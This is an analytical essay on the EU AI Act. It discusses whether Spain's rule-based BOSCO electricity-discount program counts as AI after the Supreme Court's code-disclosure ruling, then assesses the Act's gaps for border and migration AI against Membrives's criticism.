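BOSCO, the program Spain uses to check applications for the electricity discount, may not count as AI under the Act. Electricity suppliers enter an applicant's details, the program checks them against official data and returns a green or red flag, and the supplier has to follow the result. According to the Spanish Supreme Court's ruling in Civio's case (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025), the code is meant to translate the legal conditions for the discount into computer language.

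Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow human-written rules to carry out operations automatically. BOSCO seems to fit this exclusion, so the obstacle to covering it is the requirement to infer. CECU, which had asked for a broad definition that included logic-based and statistical software, instead blamed a phrase about systems adapting after deployment. But the Act says only that AI systems "may" adapt, so a system that never learns can still qualify.

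The 2026 amendments add a list of technologies for the bodies that certify AI systems. It includes expert systems and other "symbolic AI", which reason from knowledge that people have encoded, so software without machine learning can be AI in the Act's sense. But the list does not change the Act's definition, and a program that compares an income with a legal threshold is simpler than most expert systems. BOSCO is probably outside the Act, though a regulator could disagree after examining the code.

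If the program is outside the Act's definition of AI, it needs no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and no entry in the database, and a refused applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86. A machine-learning program doing the same job would trigger all three. This is because anyone who can read fixed rules can compare them with the law, whereas even the developer of a trained model may not understand how it works. A definition that included every fixed rule would also cover many spreadsheets. But being able to check fixed rules helps applicants only if someone outside the government can see them, and Civio needed almost seven years to win that access.

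Civio complained to Spain's transparency council in November 2018, after the ministry withheld information about the BOSCO program. The council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the source code, and two courts upheld the refusal. Civio said it had found that the program wrongly turned down widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the state should provide Civio with the code. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, describes the ruling as a turning point, and Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* calls it a key precedent.

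The government had argued that disclosure would infringe its copyright and help attackers reach sensitive data, such as records of disability or gender-based violence. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that publishing code can increase security risks. But that is true of all software, so treating the risk as decisive would rule out any right of access to code. Outside scrutiny can also reveal flaws early, and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. The judges gave copyright little weight because the state had written BOSCO for a public task and had no market to protect. They suggested that conditions such as confidentiality could limit any remaining risk.

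They also pointed out that no independent authority was checking whether such programs worked correctly. The AI Act is supposed to provide this kind of supervision, but only for AI. For BOSCO, applicants have to rely on transparency law, the ordinary courts and the GDPR. Spain's data-protection agency had decided in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions about individuals and doesn't just look up information. The GDPR protects people whether or not a program infers anything, so it is more useful here than the Act. However, access to the code does not explain a refusal to the applicant, and most applicants would need an expert to read the code for them.

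### The delay and the Spanish bill

Like the rules on police searches of recordings, the classification rules, the providers' duties and the FRIA for Annex III systems have been postponed to December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late. The extension to August 2030 for public authorities would cover a program that the ministry starts using before December 2027, unless its design changes significantly in the meantime.

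Other parts of the Act cover registration, complaints and the right to an explanation. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendments did not change the general start date, so these parts have applied since August 2026. The right to an explanation may have little practical effect for now, because it covers only high-risk systems and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not yet apply. A ministry could tell the widow that its program does not count as high-risk until December 2027.

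Spain's enforcement law is not ready either. According to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the lower house sent the government's bill to its economy committee on 8 June 2026 and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. In an August dossier, the Congreso still treated the bill as pending. Germany passed its own law on 28 July.

If the bill passes, AESIA will supervise high-risk systems that decide on public benefits. It could provisionally restrict or withdraw a system to protect people's rights before it finds an infringement. It would also run a single window for complaints under the Act, so the widow would not have to work out which authority is responsible. But a complaint alone would not make her a party to any sanctions case that followed. The authority could use her evidence to correct the ministry without ruling on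 her discount. Public bodies would face warnings and corrective measures instead of fines.

The bill would also require the central government and its agencies to inform the public about the AI systems they use, register them and appoint an AI officer. Its explanatory memorandum does not limit these duties to high-risk systems, so the bill could meet part of the May 2023 demand that Article 49 left out. Regional and local governments, which run many social services, would be exempt from these duties. Another clause would strengthen the secrecy of automated systems used against tax fraud, which could make it harder for a group like Civio to win access to those systems' code.

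## Membrives's assessment of the final law and its treatment of migrants

On 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act entered into force, *El Periódico de Catalunya* quoted Membrives, then at Lafede.cat, on what the law meant for migrants. She said that Europe was "fortifying itself in every possible way" and that the Act was key to going further, and described "an extra layer" of the discrimination and flagrant violation of rights that already happen at the border. Statewatch (2024) reposted the passage. No other published judgement of hers on the final law has been found in Catalan, Spanish or English.

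An ellipsis just before "an extra layer" leaves it unclear whether she meant the Act itself or the technology it permits. It would be hard to show that the Act itself discriminates. It is easier to argue that it lets authorities use tools that do, and on that reading her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Authorities already discriminate against people at Europe's borders and violate their rights.
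2. Europe is fortifying those borders by every available means.
3. AI tools that score, forecast and identify people add to the violations.
4. The Act leaves these tools legal and partly hidden from the public.
5. Therefore the Act helps Europe to fortify itself further, at the expense of people at the border.

Membrives's conclusion holds only if the Act leaves the tools legal and hidden and the tools add to the violations. In her published words, she did not make the first claim and at most hinted at the second. She may well have had the Act's "controversial exemptions" in mind, since the newspaper had just mentioned them.

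### Whether AI adds to the harm

The claim about fortification is easy to support. Fences on the EU's external borders grew from 315 km in 2014 to 2,048 km in 2022, according to a researcher at the Barcelona think tank CIDOB writing in Ara. Euronews (2023) also cites reports from the Border Violence Monitoring Network of AI being used in pushbacks, in which authorities force people back over a border before they can ask for asylum.

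AI's contribution is harder to show, because the harm usually depends on what officials do with the output. *A clear and present danger*, a briefing for Statewatch by Kilpatrick and Jones (2022), describes drones that spot a boat in distress in the Mediterranean and lead the Libyan coast guard to it. The same coordinates could instead guide a rescue ship. The briefing also cites a lawyer who linked automated watchtowers on the US–Mexico border to more deaths, as desperate people look for other ways in. That is plausible, but the lawyer's claim is a remark to a newspaper, not a study.

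Similarly, a government that forecasts 5,000 arrivals in the Canary Islands in October can prepare beds or send patrol boats to turn people back. In 2022 civil-society groups opposed an EU-funded forecasting system in an open letter, *Stop The EUMigraTool Rollout*, published by Scoop. They warned that governments could use the system to breach non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to a country where their rights are at risk. This is probably the Catalan forecasting system that *El Periódico* mentioned, since the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona coordinated the project.

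Friends of Europe's *AI-driven efficiency at what cost?* reports that supporters of AI in migration management expect it to make decisions faster, more accurate and more neutral. AI could also make decisions more consistent, since two consular officers may treat identical applications differently. But a model that learns from past decisions will also learn any prejudice in them and apply it in every consulate that uses it.

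### The €341 million and the tools that followed

*El Periódico* reported that the EU had spent €341 million on research into border AI between 2007 and 2022. The figure comes from Kilpatrick and Jones, who added up EU security-research funding for 51 projects on immigration and border control that involved "some element" of AI. Their data run only to 2020, and they published in 2022. About €181 million came from the EU's 2007–2013 research programme and €160 million from its successor, Horizon 2020. Private companies received 48% of the money. Statewatch's *EU has spent over €340 million on border AI technology* lists the Spanish firms Indra and GMV among the main recipients.

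The total averages about €24 million a year. It probably overstates spending on AI research, because AI may be a small part of some projects. It also excludes what governments pay to buy and run the systems, so it understates Europe's total spending on border AI. A later report, EuroMed Rights and Statewatch's *Europe's techno borders* (2023), found more than €250 million for 49 projects between 2014 and 2022. The periods overlap, so the two totals cannot be added.

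*El Periódico* also wrote that the money had paid to deploy biometric systems in Spain. Research grants mostly pay for development and trials, but AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech* found that the EU designs such projects to lead to use. Earlier projects informed EUROSUR, the European border surveillance system.

More recent findings are similar. Statewatch's *Automating authority* (2025) reports that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's migration databases, is building tools to profile travellers, and that the EU Asylum Agency is developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from their speech. The border agency Frontex, a likely user of the technology, now helps set the EU's research priorities and so has a say in what the EU funds. Chiusi's *Automation on the Move* (2025) examines SEAGUARD and BorderForce, two EU projects on mobile AI surveillance that started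 in late 2024, and finds that they focus disproportionately on defence. The Pulitzer Center describes research at the Swiss institute Idiap, using more than 10,000 artificial identities, on recognising people at borders by their face and gait.

In Spain, porCausa and Centre Delàs' *Fronteras “inteligentes”, democracias negligentes* (2026) criticises governments for handing surveillance, identification and risk analysis to private firms, especially defence and technology companies. Like IA Ciudadana, it attacks techno-solutionism.

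These findings mostly cover who is building and funding which tools, so they are better evidence that border AI is spreading than that it discriminates. La Spina (2026) argues in *La metamorfosis “inteligente”* that smart borders reproduce stereotyped categories of migrants. Error rates by nationality would be stronger evidence of discrimination, but outsiders can rarely calculate them without access to the systems.

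### What the Act permits at borders

The May 2023 letter had asked for bans on certain uses of AI in migration control. Kilpatrick and Jones had set out such demands in detail a year earlier. Their demands largely matched amendments proposed by a coalition that included EDRi.

| Use in migration control | Demand in 2022 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detectors and emotion recognition | Ban | High-risk |
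| Scoring the risk that an individual poses | Ban | High-risk |
| Recognising an asylum seeker's dialect or accent | Ban | Probably high-risk, as an aid to examining the claim |
| Forecasting migration | High-risk, with a ban on use to stop people moving | Not listed |
| Border surveillance | High-risk | High-risk if it detects or identifies people, except for checks of travel documents |

Article 5 has no ban specific to migration. Its general bans, such as the one on scraping facial images from the internet in bulk, also apply to border authorities. But the ban on predicting crime from a person's profile does not cover software that flags people as likely to overstay a visa, because overstaying is an administrative offence in Spain, not a crime.

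The final law is still stricter than the Commission's proposal, under which Kilpatrick and Jones expected drones, watchtowers and other surveillance to count as low-risk. They also complained that the proposal did not mention international duties towards refugees. Recital 60 now says that authorities must not use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or the principle of non-refoulement, although a recital only guides interpretation and creates no duty of its own.

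The law's clearest gap is migration forecasting. Parliament's 2023 text would have listed systems that predict migration movements as high-risk, but the negotiators dropped them. Annex III covers systems that assess, detect or identify individuals, and a forecast of arrivals does none of these. A government can therefore use forecasts to plan patrols without meeting any of the duties for high-risk systems.

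### National security, the closed register and the databases

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI that authorities use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption considerably. Cameras on the Melilla fence would be exempt if Spain used them only to watch for an armed attack, but the Act would apply once border guards also used them to detect migrants. But a ministry could call ordinary border control national security, and outsiders would struggle to challenge the label because the ministry would not have to register an exempt system.

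For systems that the Act does cover, Article 49 creates a closed section of the EU database where police, asylum and border authorities register. Only the Commission and the supervising authorities can read the entries. The entries omit the description of a system's data and logic. They also omit the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment, which a ministry that pays benefits must publish. Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny* calls this regime a "silicon curtain of secrecy" and says that a group of police officials from the member states worked to weaken the Act's safeguards.

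Authorities have a good reason to keep a scanner's technical settings secret, because smugglers who knew which lorries it misses would use those lorries. That doesn't justify hiding the fact that an authority uses a scanner or which groups it might harm. The supervisor, which must be a data-protection authority or a similarly independent body, can at least see the entry.

Under Article 111, AI components of the EU's large databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they are in service before 2 August 2027. These databases include the Visa Information System, the fingerprint database Eurodac and the travel-authorisation system ETIAS. The deadline is only five months later than the one for public authorities' other older high-risk systems. The bans in Article 5 already apply to these components, so Digital Watch's *EU criticised for secretive security AI plans* overstates the exemption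 when it describes a full one for certain high-risk systems until 2031.

### A visa application from Tangier

A student in Tangier applies to the Spanish consulate for a visa, and software rates her as likely to overstay. The Act treats this use as high-risk, and the provider cannot claim an exemption because the software profiles her. Once the duties apply, the provider will have to check the quality of the training data, and the Spanish authority will have to assess the effect on applicants' rights and assign someone competent to oversee the system.

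The student will not be able to find the system in the public register. Her right to an explanation is also doubtful, because Article 2 extends the Act to affected people "located in the Union" and she is in Morocco. Better training data would benefit her wherever she lives, so Statewatch goes too far in concluding that the Act gives no protection to people who apply for visas from abroad. But she has little means of enforcing the Act's duties on training data herself, and if the software is an older component of the Visa Information System, they may not apply until the end of 2030.

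She does have rights under other laws. The EU Visa Code gives her the right to know why she was refused a visa and to appeal, and the GDPR covers the consulate's use of her data. Other laws can also be stricter than the Act. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice barred authorities from using self-learning AI to screen air passengers' records for terrorism and serious crime. The Act does not override such limits. Annex III covers migration systems only where other law permits their use, and Recital 63 states that a high-risk classification does not make a use lawful.

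### Whether the Act makes things worse

The main problem with Membrives's conclusion is that it is hard to see how the Act adds to discrimination compared with having no Act. Before the Act, no general EU law on AI restricted border systems, and governments could already buy them subject to data-protection, asylum and human-rights law. The Act leaves those laws in force and adds duties, even if the duties are late and partly secret. It does clearly leave migrants with less protection than the law the campaign wanted.

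The Act could be "key to going further" in one way. Kilpatrick and Jones point out that the Commission also meant it to build a European AI market that could export its products. Showing that a lie detector meets the Act's requirements may make it easier for a firm to sell it to a border agency and for a minister to defend the purchase. If that effect were large enough, the Act could increase the number of harmful systems in use, even if each one were somewhat safer. There is no evidence of this yet, and the main duties for high-risk systems have not started to apply.

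Her criticism is strongest as an objection to unequal protection. The Act gives people at the border less transparency than people who apply for benefits, even though a wrong decision can send an asylum seeker back to danger. Worries about smuggling explain only part of that difference.

### Other verdicts on the final law

The officials who negotiated the Act were much more positive. When the deal was reached in December 2023, Carme Artigas, who led the talks for Spain, called it a historic achievement and said it balanced innovation with respect for citizens' fundamental rights. In March 2024 Brando Benifei, who had negotiated for Parliament, presented the Act as the world's first binding law of its kind and said it would combat discrimination and protect workers and citizens. Both defences are fair with regard to the new bans and duties, but neither addresses Membrives's complaint, which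 mainly concerns people who are not EU citizens.

CECU took a more mixed view in February 2024, when it compared a leaked version of the final text with what it had asked for since 2022. It gave slightly more positive marks than negative ones, and several neutral ones. The gains were mostly in the bans on manipulative and exploitative practices and in new rights for consumers. The losses were mostly in how much AI the Act covers, who decides what is high-risk, and what the police may do with biometrics. Some marks were generous. For example, CECU gave the rules for general-purpose models a positive mark under a heading that called them insufficient.

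CECU's balanced review doesn't contradict Membrives's alarm, because it has no item on migration or borders. CECU, a consumer organisation, was judging what the Act does for customers, whereas Membrives was concerned with migrants, who gained less.

Groups that work on migration were closer to her view. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, in a statement published by EDRi, argued that the Act creates a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national-security authorities and exempts them from its most important rules. Yovan (2025), in *El Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea*, also finds a separate regime for migration. That description fits the closed register, but border authorities still have to assess the effects on people's rights and provide human oversight. La Spina, in *The European regulation on AI in the face of the biases*, argues more moderately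 that the EU's rules are too narrow to counter the harm that badly designed or trained algorithms do to migrants.

An April 2024 civil-society statement said the Act fails to set a gold standard for human rights. That is easier to defend than Membrives's claim, because a law can fall well short of a gold standard and still leave migrants better protected than before.
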